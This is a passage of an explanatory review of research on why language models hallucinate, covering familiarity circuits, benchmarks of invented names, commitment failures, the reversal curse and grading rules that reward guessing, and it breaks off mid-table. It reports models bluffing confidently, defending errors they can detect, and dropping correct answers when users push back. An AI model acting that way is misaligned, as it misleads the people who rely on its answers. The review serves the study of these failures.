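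But when asked directly whether it was sure it knew something, Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. A model's report of what it knows can evidently be wrong even when its internal activity distinguishes known names from unknown ones.

### How far to trust the graphs

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. The Batkin circuit is good evidence that such a mechanism can operate in Haiku, but we can infer little from it about how many of Haiku's refusals work this way.

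*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail. In a small 18-layer test model, the best imitation network picked the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, in a set that excluded easy ones. To study a single prompt, the researchers add correction terms so that the outputs match exactly. But two networks can produce the same output in different ways, so a perfect match doesn't prove that the graph shows the real mechanism.

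The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given. Ferrando and colleagues found that familiarity changes attention, so a graph could correctly trace the suppression of "can't answer" and still miss part of what recognising a name does.

The interventions are stronger evidence than the graphs because they change the real model, and because the researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring the results. However, the researchers had to push features much harder than the prompts do. Ferrando and colleagues likewise added vectors about twice as large as the model's own activity at that point. Pushes that large show what a feature can do, which may be more than it normally does. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have identified only part of the mechanism.

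### Replications in 2026

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) is the closest replication in a newer model, Google's Gemma-4-12B. Brzezinka used questions in Polish with the names of 42 well-known athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones, then computed a "familiarity" direction by subtracting the model's average activity on the obscure and invented names from its average on the well-known names.

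Pushing the model along this direction cut refusals about unfamiliar athletes from 73% to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies for them. Pushing the other way raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Random pushes of the same size produced no refusals and ruined the text. The effect is much larger than the one Ferrando and colleagues got from their known-name feature. But Brzezinka tested the direction on the same athletes used to derive it, and applied the push at every token of the answer as well as in the question. Brzezinka doesn't claim to have shown that the model's refusals normally depend on this signal.

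The largest models that Brzezinka tested from three other families, Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3, didn't refuse once in 1,600 answers each. But a simple classifier told real names from invented ones using only a model's activity before it answered, scoring 0.86 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. Spelling explains part of this, because a classifier given only the names' spelling scored 0.79. The rest suggests that these models detect when a name is unfamiliar but answer anyway.

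A study of very small models challenges the idea that refusal is the default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which got 235 right, declined 147 and got 402 wrong. It declined only questions about events after its training data ended. When asked about obscure older facts, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards, it gave a wrong name.

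Kazei found a feature that produces the opening of a refusal, but no comparable one for confabulation among 32,768 candidates. Answering therefore seems to be the default in this model, with a recent date triggering the refusal. Pushing the model towards refusal where it had answered wrongly made nearly all of those responses start like refusals, typically with "As". Only about 30% ended as refusals, because the model often went on to state an answer. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers almost unchanged.

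Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, refused 97.5% of the recent questions it did not answer correctly. Kazei groups it with Claude and Gemma based on its behaviour rather than a circuit inside it. The difference probably comes from post-training, since Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions it had confidently got wrong.

Post-training may also explain why two of the models Ferrando and colleagues studied abstain at different rates. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested how well models could describe people and things, and Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both succeeded on 38.8% of the questions. Gemma hallucinated on 58.7% of all questions, so it abstained on less than 3%, while Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and so abstained on about 31%. Both models have features for known and unknown names, so having these features doesn't determine how often a model abstains.

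These studies changed refusals only in Haiku, whose size Anthropic hasn't disclosed, and in models with at most 12 billion parameters. They offer no direct evidence that the circuit exists in the leading models of 2026.

### PhantomBench

Researchers can test how models respond to unfamiliar names without access to the models' internal activity. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated 62,411 plausible terms and names for things that don't exist. To make terms, a program joined pieces of real words and put the result into an existing term. For example, it combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", which replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to make "entermolecule chemistry". To make names, it joined a common pattern to a more specific phrase, as in "Battle for Wagner". It discarded any term or name that appeared in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of text.

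Some questions asked whether the thing exists. Others took its existence for granted and asked what it means, when it began or where it happened. The hallucination rate is the share of all questions to which the model gave an answer instead of abstaining. These are some of the rates for invented terms:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
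| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% | 16% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3% | 8% | 2% | 3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4% | 14% | 7% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11% | 51% | 6% | 22% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never claimed that an invented term was real, but it made up meanings for about a third of them. So whether the model uses its ability to detect invented terms depends on the question. Larger models weren't reliably better. Qwen 3 improved up to 14 billion parameters but did worse at 32 billion, and the large Llama model did worse than the small one on three of the four question types.

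Qwen 3 14B abstained on 84% to 98% of the questions in PhantomBench's smaller test sets, depending on the type, but never refused in Brzezinka's tests, which used Polish prompts. This difference is hard to explain unless the language, the wording or the kind of name affects whether the model refuses. Its lack of refusals in Brzezinka's tests is therefore not a fixed property of the model.

The rates for questions about meaning probably overstate fabrication. One invented term, "levamisole dermatitis", combines the name of a real drug with the word for skin inflammation. A model could work out a sensible meaning from these parts, yet explaining the term without a caveat would count as a hallucination. But the benchmark misses false statements in replies that abstain. Jung and Gonen checked 64 such replies and found false claims about related subjects in 17% of them.

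They also compared invented concepts with rare real ones, which appeared at most 15 times in the text collection. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and test set, abstention on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with abstention on rare ones and 0.322 with abstention on common ones. Part of this similarity reflects a general willingness to abstain, because some of the most cautious models also declined many questions about real concepts.

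The similarity fits Brzezinka's earlier study of Bielik, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), in which the familiarity signal gave obscure real people and invented ones fairly similar scores. Rates can still differ when the correlation is high, and *HalluHard* (2026) found that models abstain more often on invented items than on obscure real ones. A few mentions in the training text may be enough to make a name look familiar without supplying the fact being asked for.

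### Questions without an unfamiliar name

Many false answers don't involve an unfamiliar name. When GPT-4 answered a coded message with a speech from *Hamlet*, there was no name for it to recognise. The AA-Omniscience question about the heating value of coal coke contains only familiar terms. If the tested models have a similar circuit, recognising those terms would make them more likely to answer, whether or not they had learned the figure. This could contribute to GPT-5.5's many wrong answers, though nobody can tell from test scores.

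Even when a name is unknown, recognition isn't the only influence on whether a model makes up an answer. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four models on made-up subjects and 15 relations, the kinds of fact a question can ask for. A relation is "linear" if one simple formula turns the model's representation of any subject into its representation of the answer. The more linear the relation, the more often the models made up an answer, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. A circuit that responded only to the name would have treated all 15 relations alike. The researchers suggest that a linear relation's formula produces a plausible answer for any subject, known or not, which makes the gap in knowledge harder to detect.

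Parts of the mechanism seem to extend beyond names. Haiku's "can't answer" features also respond when the assistant questions the premise of a user's request. Ferrando and colleagues found a more general feature in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model. It responds to phrases about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. Before the model began to answer, this feature was typically more active on questions the model would get wrong than on those it would get right, and it separated the two with a score of 0.73. The test excluded questions the model refused, so these were cases in which the model showed some sign of uncertainty but still answered.

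## Wrong answers from models that hold the right one

A model can give a wrong answer even when its probabilities favour the right one. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, describe a question whose answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. The model gave about half its probability to tokens that could begin the cathedral's name, but started its answer with "Mos", the beginning of "Moscow".

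This can happen because a correct answer often has several possible wordings, and each has its own probability:

| First token | Probability | Could begin a correct answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Mos | 0.312 | no |
| Saint | 0.244 | yes |
| C | 0.131 | yes |
| St | 0.115 | yes |

The researchers set the temperature to zero, so the model always chose the most probable token, "Mos", and always got the answer wrong. The three correct tokens have a combined probability of 0.490, and rarer variants bring the total to 0.501. If the model had compared answers instead of tokens, the cathedral would have come first. Random sampling would also have started a correct answer in about half of all runs.

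### Testing whether the right answer was available

To look for such cases, Yeom and colleagues put 3,000 short factual questions to nine instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow instructions) from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. Each question had a set of accepted answers, typically 5 to 20 wordings. The researchers added up the probabilities of the first tokens of these wordings at the point where the model begins its answer. If the total was at least 0.2 and the final answer was still wrong, they counted a "commitment failure". The table shows six of the models, with percentages of all wrong answers in brackets.

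| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Commitment failures with a wrong first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 (2.9%) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2,117 | 667 (32%) | 128 (6.0%) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 (6.0%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 (3.3%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 178 (8.8%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 (10.2%) |

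The larger models made fewer errors, but a larger share of their errors were commitment failures. In most of these, the first token was right and the answer went wrong later, as when a model writes "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". As Yeom and colleagues acknowledge, a high probability for "Adam" is poor evidence that the model had the economist's name available, since many names start that way. Cases with a wrong first token are clearer, but they make up only 3% to 10% of wrong answers.

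Even in those cases, a total of 0.2 can come from guessing. A model that has learned only that the answer is one of the four Beatles might give each name a probability of 0.25. The right name would count as available, even though the model would be wrong three times out of four. The trend with size still holds at a threshold of 0.4, which rules out an even guess among four names but not between two.

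### Size and instruction tuning

Split wordings cause some errors, as in the cathedral example, but they are a minor cause in large instruction-tuned models. In the typical first-token failure of Qwen2.5 72B, one wording had nearly all of the correct answer's probability, and the wrong token was 1.65 times as probable as all the correct wordings together. Grouping tokens by meaning before choosing fixed about 2% of first-token failures in the two largest instruction-tuned models and 6% to 7% in their base versions.

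Instruction tuning made models more confident in their wrong choices. In first-token failures, the average probability of the wrong token rose from 0.31 in the smallest tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, but stayed near 0.3 in base models. This fits other evidence that post-training can damage calibration. Simhi and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that models sometimes make highly confident errors on questions they can answer, and that uncertainty-based methods fail to prevent these errors.

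Yeom and colleagues also attribute the rise in commitment failures to instruction tuning, but their figures support that less well. The rate was higher in the tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B than in the base version (47% against 40%), but nearly the same in the two versions of Qwen2.5 72B (41% and 42%). Size alone may explain most of the increase, because larger models learn more facts and so more often give some probability to the right answer, including on questions they get wrong.

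### Facts known separately but not used together

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether models use facts that they can state when asked directly. They paired similar scientists from Wikipedia and, for each pair, wrote a description that fits both, followed by a fact that rules one out. The model had to choose between the two names. In their illustration, the names are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, and the description is of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity. A model may still answer "Einstein" because text so often links him with relativity.

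The team also asked two separate questions about the deciding fact, one for each scientist. These are the error counts for 2,925 pairs:

| Model and setting | Errors with names only | Errors despite two correct separate answers | Errors with both profiles in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 699 | 424 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 182 | 66 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 1,089 | 600 | 99 |
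| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 309 | 140 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 344 | 198 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 300 | 159 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low thinking | 73 | 57 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high thinking | 92 | 74 | 0 |

Between 36% and 80% of the errors occurred even though the model had answered both separate questions correctly. Gemini had the highest share, but it made few errors overall. It also helped to write the questions, which may have given it an advantage. Adding the profiles to the prompt nearly eliminated errors, so the models could compare two scientists when the prompt contained the facts. Given only the names, they had to recall the right fact and apply it in the same answer.

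These errors are also hard to detect. In a separate test with Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy scored 0.53, close to chance and far below its average in Farquhar and colleagues' tests. Hu and colleagues note that models often make these errors confidently.

They attribute the errors to shortcuts from pretraining. Their theorem implies that the wrong answer will be more probable than the right one if the association behind the wrong answer is much more common in the training text. But the theorem assumes that the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two answers. The deciding fact in the prompt should change that balance, so the theorem assumes that the model has failed to use the fact and doesn't explain why.

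A simple preference for famous names doesn't explain it either. In all eight settings, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. Hu and colleagues suggest that specific associations, such as a link between a person and an award, matter instead. This is plausible, but they couldn't count those associations in the training text.

In a second test, the prompt itself contains the constraint. For example, when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. On 500 everyday choices of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. These errors are bad decisions rather than invented facts, but they resemble GPT-4's decoding of "chanted" as "changed", because in both cases the model follows a familiar pattern instead of what the prompt requires.

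### After a false correction

A model may also abandon a correct answer it has already given. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) selected questions that a model answered correctly in two different wordings. They then contradicted the model up to four times, growing more insistent and finally appealing to authority. Llama 3.2 3B adopted the false answer on 300 of 313 questions, and Qwen 3.5 9B did so on 159 of 287.

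Once a model had given in, the researchers saved the conversation and repeated the original question with different parts of the history removed. Each version told the model to answer from its own knowledge and disregard earlier claims. In 46 such cases, Llama 3.2 3B gave these results:

| History before the repeated question | Correct answers out of 46 |
|---|---|
| The full conversation, including the false answer | 16 |
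| Only the first question and the model's correct answer | 32 |
| The first question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 |
| None | 41 |

Llama had not lost the facts, since it gave most of them again once the false claims were removed. But similar comparisons for a Qwen and a DeepSeek model were not significant after correction for multiple tests, and Qwen 3.5 4B usually returned to the right answer even with the conversation intact. An earlier Llama run with the full history produced only 7 correct answers, so the Llama result also depends on the set-up.

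The form of the pressure also affected how often models gave in. Twelve alternative wordings of the contradiction lowered the average rate for three models by 13 to 29 percentage points. Spreading the same claims over several turns, instead of putting them all in the last one, raised the rate for Qwen 3.5 4B by 27 points.

In some of these errors, the model may be agreeing with the user rather than failing to recall the answer. Dutta and colleagues make no claim about how the models store facts. They tested a rule that rechecks a changed answer in fresh conversations. The rule removed the few false answers that had persisted but also rejected valid corrections. On a separate set of 200 questions with genuine corrections, it reduced the number of correct answers from 163 to zero.

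### Models as judges of their own answers

Evidence that models can assess what they know goes back to at least 2022. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic asked models to propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true, called P(True). The estimates were encouraging across many tasks and improved when the model first saw several of its own answers to the question. The team also trained models to predict the probability that they knew the answer before proposing one, called P(IK) for "I know". The models did this well overall, but their predictions were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

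A model's self-assessments can still contradict its answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as a brown, fibrous coal but, when asked whether it knew the answer, said it didn't. On another question, the model said it didn't know when asked directly, then gave a detailed wrong answer when asked whether it knew. Further training made its responses agree in both cases.

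Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* that models also defend errors they can recognise in a separate conversation. When asked whether 9,677 is prime, GPT-4 answered "No" and said it equals 13 × 745. The number is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9,685. In a new conversation, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

In one study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. Both models began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. When the models were later asked to check false claims they had made to support their answers, GPT-3.5 identified 67% as false and GPT-4 identified 87%. The correct reply to these checks was always negative, so a model that rejected every claim would have scored 100%. In at least one case, however, GPT-4 also corrected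 the claim by naming the college that a senator had actually attended.

Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing and attribute it to the model committing to an answer early. A transformer can do only limited computation before its first token, too little to test whether a large number is prime. Once it has written "No", the most coherent continuation is an explanation of why the number isn't prime. GPT-4 therefore may not have had the right answer to the original question, although it could reject the false explanation.

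Asking the models to work step by step removed all errors on the senator questions and greatly reduced the rest. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors included a claim that it could identify as false when checking the claim separately. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in written reasoning, in which a model settles on a wrong path early. After that point, including more of the reasoning makes the failure harder to detect from token probabilities.

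### The reversal curse

In the reversal curse, unlike the cathedral example, the right answer isn't visible in the model's probabilities. For *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When the training sentences gave the description before the name, GPT-3 could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time. When the sentences gave the name first, its accuracy on the same task was zero. The right name was no more probable than a random one, so adding up the probabilities of different wordings would not have helped.

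GPT-4 showed a similar imbalance with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold personal information, which could lower the second figure, but Llama 1 base models had the same difficulty without such training.

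The direction of training is a more likely cause of these failures than a lack of logic, because models can reverse a fact stated in the prompt. Predicting the next token teaches a model to produce later words from earlier ones, so a sentence that starts with Hawthorne gives it no practice at producing his name from the title. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) also trained models on reversed text, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversal tasks. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one such task for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, and 0% for Llama. These results are more direct evidence than the cipher results that left-to-right prediction causes errors, because the error rate changed with the training method.

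The gap is smaller in newer models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. Thinking before answering cut the gap from nine points to two. In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could recognise answers that they failed to produce. Many of these facts probably appear in both directions in the training text, so the result doesn't contradict Berglund and colleagues, who found zero reverse recall for facts that models had seen in only one direction.

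### Stored facts and usable knowledge

A signal that researchers can read from a model may not be knowledge the model can use. Yeom and colleagues trained classifiers to predict, from the internal activity of tuned Qwen models, whether a multiple-choice answer would be right before the model wrote anything. The classifiers' scores ranged from 0.64 for the smallest model to 0.84 for the 9-billion-parameter one. But models make more errors on questions about obscure subjects, so a classifier could do well by detecting obscurity rather than any trace of the right answer. Researchers also need a list of correct answers to compute the probability totals, which a model about to write "Mos" does not have.

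Experiments that change a model's activity avoid part of this objection. Raising or suppressing features for known names changes whether a model answers, which shows that the network can use that signal but not that it holds the particular fact in question. The separate questions in the scientist test come closer to showing that it does, because the model states the facts itself, but each question also directs it to the relevant fact.

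Calderon and colleagues rely on behaviour alone, counting a fact as "encoded" if the model can complete the original Wikipedia passage, or answer a question placed after that passage, more than half the time. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall about a quarter to a third without thinking. The definitions widen this gap, because success on either passage task counts as encoding, while recall requires success on all four ordinary questions, two in each direction.

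The effect of thinking is better evidence that models can use the facts they have stored. When they could think before answering, models trained to reason recalled 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they had previously missed, but at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The models received no outside hints, and the questions needed no chain of deductions. Some of these gains may still come from inference, since a model that has stored a fact has probably stored related ones too.

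Most of the facts that the models failed to recall in this test, including rare ones, were therefore stored in them in some form. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages but could recall only 63.3% of those without thinking. Facts in Wikipedia are still far better documented than a stranger's birthday, so the theory of facts seen once may hold for more obscure facts, which this test didn't cover. When recall failed, the models rarely abstained. Partial, evasive and ungradable replies together made up less than 5% of responses, although the instruction to give only a concise answer may have made the models less likely to say that they didn't know.

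## Two models on one quiz: how grading rewards guessing

Several of the models described so far showed signs of uncertainty and answered anyway. Most tests encourage this, because "I don't know" earns no points. Kalai and colleagues demonstrate the effect with SimpleQA, a quiz of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years Antonio de Padua María Severino López de Santa Anna y Pérez de Lebrón was vice president. They gave the quiz to two small OpenAI reasoning models from 2025, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, first with only the questions and then with an added instruction to guess when unsure.

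| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini first on the bare questions. Over the whole quiz, it gave about 200 more right answers than GPT-5-mini, but also about 2,400 more wrong ones. If the grading deducted even a tenth of a point for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini would be ahead.

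When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and became slightly more accurate than o4-mini, reversing their earlier order. Its lower score without the instruction therefore came from abstaining, not from knowing less. It answered an additional 62% or so of the questions but gained only 5.8 percentage points in accuracy, so roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was right. Without the instruction, it had mostly held back answers that would have been wrong, but only 43% of the answers it did give were right.

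For an earlier run, Kalai and colleagues reported an accuracy of 24% and an error rate of 75% for o4-mini, and 22% and 26% for GPT-5-mini, in a September 2025 post on OpenAI's website. GPT-5-mini's accuracy differs by six points between the runs, which is more than the gap between the two models in either run. Variation between runs could therefore explain the models' difference in accuracy, but their difference in error rates is far too large for that.

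### Why a guess beats a blank

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with a probability p of being right scores p on average, which is better than abstaining unless p is zero. If the question has a correct answer and only finitely many candidates, a model can always find one with a probability above zero, because the candidates' probabilities add up to at least 1. Abstaining is therefore never its best response, however little it knows. For example, someone who guesses the birthdays of 1,000 strangers will get two or three right on average, instead of the zero they would get by leaving every line blank.

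A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. With no penalty, the model scores 0.3 points on average by giving it. If a wrong answer loses one point, the average falls to 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the model scores higher by abstaining.

In general, if a wrong answer costs L points, answering scores p − (1 − p)L on average. That is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). Calling this threshold t and solving for the penalty gives

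L = t/(1 − t)

so a test that wants answers only above a confidence of t should charge t/(1 − t) points for each error. The table shows the average score for two answers, one with a 30% chance of being right and one with an 80% chance.

| Threshold t | Penalty L | Answering at 30% | Answering at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

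(The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, and the *Nature* version has 3.) A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving one point for a right answer, t points for an abstention and nothing for an error. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, an answer is worth giving only when its chance of being right exceeds 75%.

Exams for people have long used such rules. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the competitions of the Mathematical Association of America, and earlier versions of the American SAT. The old SAT deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. By the formula, that sets the threshold at 20%, the chance that a blind guess is right. A student who knew nothing therefore gained no points on average by guessing, but one who could rule out even one option should still guess.

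### Stating the penalty in the question

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. In November 2025, Kalai and his co-authors asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three were wrong. GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Making up what an acronym stands for does less harm than making up the weight limit for a lift. The net score on AA-Omniscience takes off one point per error, which makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence. That threshold seems too low for a question about a lift's weight limit and may be too high for a pub quiz.

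The researchers propose writing the scoring rule into the question itself, which they call an open rubric. Earlier work mostly applied penalties during scoring without stating them in the question. A model then has to guess how confident it should be before answering, and the ranking depends partly on which model's habits happen to match the hidden rule. Two models might have the same factual knowledge and estimate their chances of being right equally well, but one answers whenever it is at least 50% sure and the other only when it is at least 90% sure. The first scores higher if each error loses one point, and the second scores higher if each error loses nine. If the question states the penalty, one model can do best under both rules by adjusting how sure it must be to answer.

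The preprint calls this ability "behavioural calibration". A model has it if it answers when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold and abstains otherwise. Testers can check this by comparing the model's right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking it for a percentage. This also spares models from unnatural statements such as the preprint's example, "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th".

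### A consistency check on four models

Kalai and colleagues tested whether scoring rules could affect a developer's choices by checking which scores would favour adopting a simple method for reducing hallucination. In this method, the model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. Like semantic entropy, this check catches answers that change from run to run but misses errors that the model repeats.

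The researchers ran it in February 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models of the time. These are the results with no scoring rule in the prompt. The error rates are calculated from the published scores, so rounding may put them off by a point.

| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
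| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers and one-seventh of the right ones. Most people who rely on the answers would accept that tradeoff. But accuracy fell for all four models, from 49% to 42% in GPT-5's case, so a developer who compared only accuracy might reject the check.

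The picture changes with a penalty or a stated rule. These are GPT-5's average scores per question:

| Scoring | No check | With check |
|---|---|---|
| Rule not stated, no penalty | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Rule not stated, penalty of 1 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Rule stated, no penalty | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Rule stated, penalty of 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

When the rule was stated, the check helped every model at every penalty tested, including zero. But under the rule, models should never abstain when the penalty is zero, so in that case the researchers had each model pick the better of its two answers instead of withholding them when they disagreed. The check no longer lowered accuracy because it no longer produced abstentions. This is a fair test of the system they propose, which adapts to the stakes, but it doesn't show that a fixed check would stop lowering accuracy.

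Penalising errors is enough to favour the check, even when the prompt doesn't mention the penalty. With one point deducted per error, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. The open rubric also lets the model do well on both accuracy and a penalised score, without giving up one for the other. The models do respond to a stated penalty. Without any check, stating the penalty of 1 raised the scores of all four, by between 0.03 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.20 for Grok 4.

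All four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, their average scores without the check were below zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. An open rubric exposes this overconfidence but doesn't correct it. The models knew the rule, so the remaining fault must be in how they judged their chances of being right or how they acted on that judgement.

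The comparison between models means little because the researchers used default settings and did not adjust for cost. The check also needs three model calls instead of the one an ordinary answer needs. The whole experiment cost $2,778.56, largely because these models write long reasoning before they answer.

### Ten benchmarks and their treatment of "I don't know"

A bad scoring rule would matter little if only one quiz used it, so Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks that appeared on influential leaderboards in mid-2025. The benchmarks came from Stanford's HELM Capabilities, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, the programming benchmark SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from dozens of fields.

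Nine of the ten benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR are multiple-choice tests without an "I don't know" option. The mathematics tests compare the final answer with a known one. SWE-bench runs a program's tests on the model's repair, so an honest "I couldn't fix this" scores the same as a repair that breaks the program. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair one with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so an admission of ignorance could easily score lower than a reply containing hallucinations.

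Some of these tests use a language model to judge whether an answer is equivalent to the correct one. Such graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. This adds another incentive to bluff, because a wrong answer can earn a point that it wouldn't get from an exact comparison.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. Most of the models tested had errors above 70%. But calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that always states 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero if all its answers were false, and the worst possible error if they were all correct.

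Separate tests for hallucination already exist, and Kalai and his co-authors doubt that more of them would help. They contrast hallucination with a chatbot's habit of opening replies with "Certainly". One extra test can discourage that habit because dropping the word doesn't lower any other score. But declining to answer lowers a model's score on nearly every other test, so a single hallucination benchmark has to outweigh all of them.

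The June 2025 survey was small and is now partly out of date. Artificial Analysis has included AA-Omniscience in its main index since January 2026, so at least one prominent ranking now penalizes errors. Anthropic reported the same kind of net score in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.6. Neither evaluation states the penalty as an open rubric would, though models taking AA-Omniscience are told that abstaining is better than being wrong.

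### From the scoreboard to the model

Scoring a model on a benchmark doesn't change its parameters, and Kalai and colleagues concede in OpenAI's post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The argument therefore depends on scores influencing the model in some other way, and there are two possibilities. Developers may choose training data, methods and finished versions by their benchmark scores. Or they may use the same right-or-wrong scoring as the reward in reinforcement learning, which does change the parameters.

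To see how the second route works, suppose a model tries one question many times during training. It abstains on half of the attempts and guesses on the rest, and one guess in ten is right. Only the correct guesses earn a reward. Training makes rewarded behavior more likely, so the model guesses more often. On the *Mixture of Experts* podcast, Chris Hay, an IBM engineer, compared this to giving a model a cookie for each right answer, according to IBM's online magazine, IBM Think. The explanation is plausible, but Hay offered no measurements to support it.

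One piece of evidence is that GPT-4 became less calibrated during post-training. The GPT-4 Technical Report (OpenAI, 2023) put the average gap between the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions and its accuracy at 0.007 after pretraining and 0.074 after post-training. A right-or-wrong reward would be expected to cause some loss of calibration. If a model gives answer A a 60% chance and B a 40% chance and samples in proportion, it is right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If it always says A, it is right 60% of the time. The reward therefore favours putting all the probability on A, so the model's probabilities no longer reflect its uncertainty. But GPT-4's post-training relied heavily on human preferences, and the questions offered only the letters A to D, with no way to abstain. The report's plots show that post-training distorted the model's confidence, but they don't show whether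 benchmark scores contributed.

PersonQA, OpenAI's own test of facts about public figures, is closer to the question. The company's system card for o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) gave these results:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
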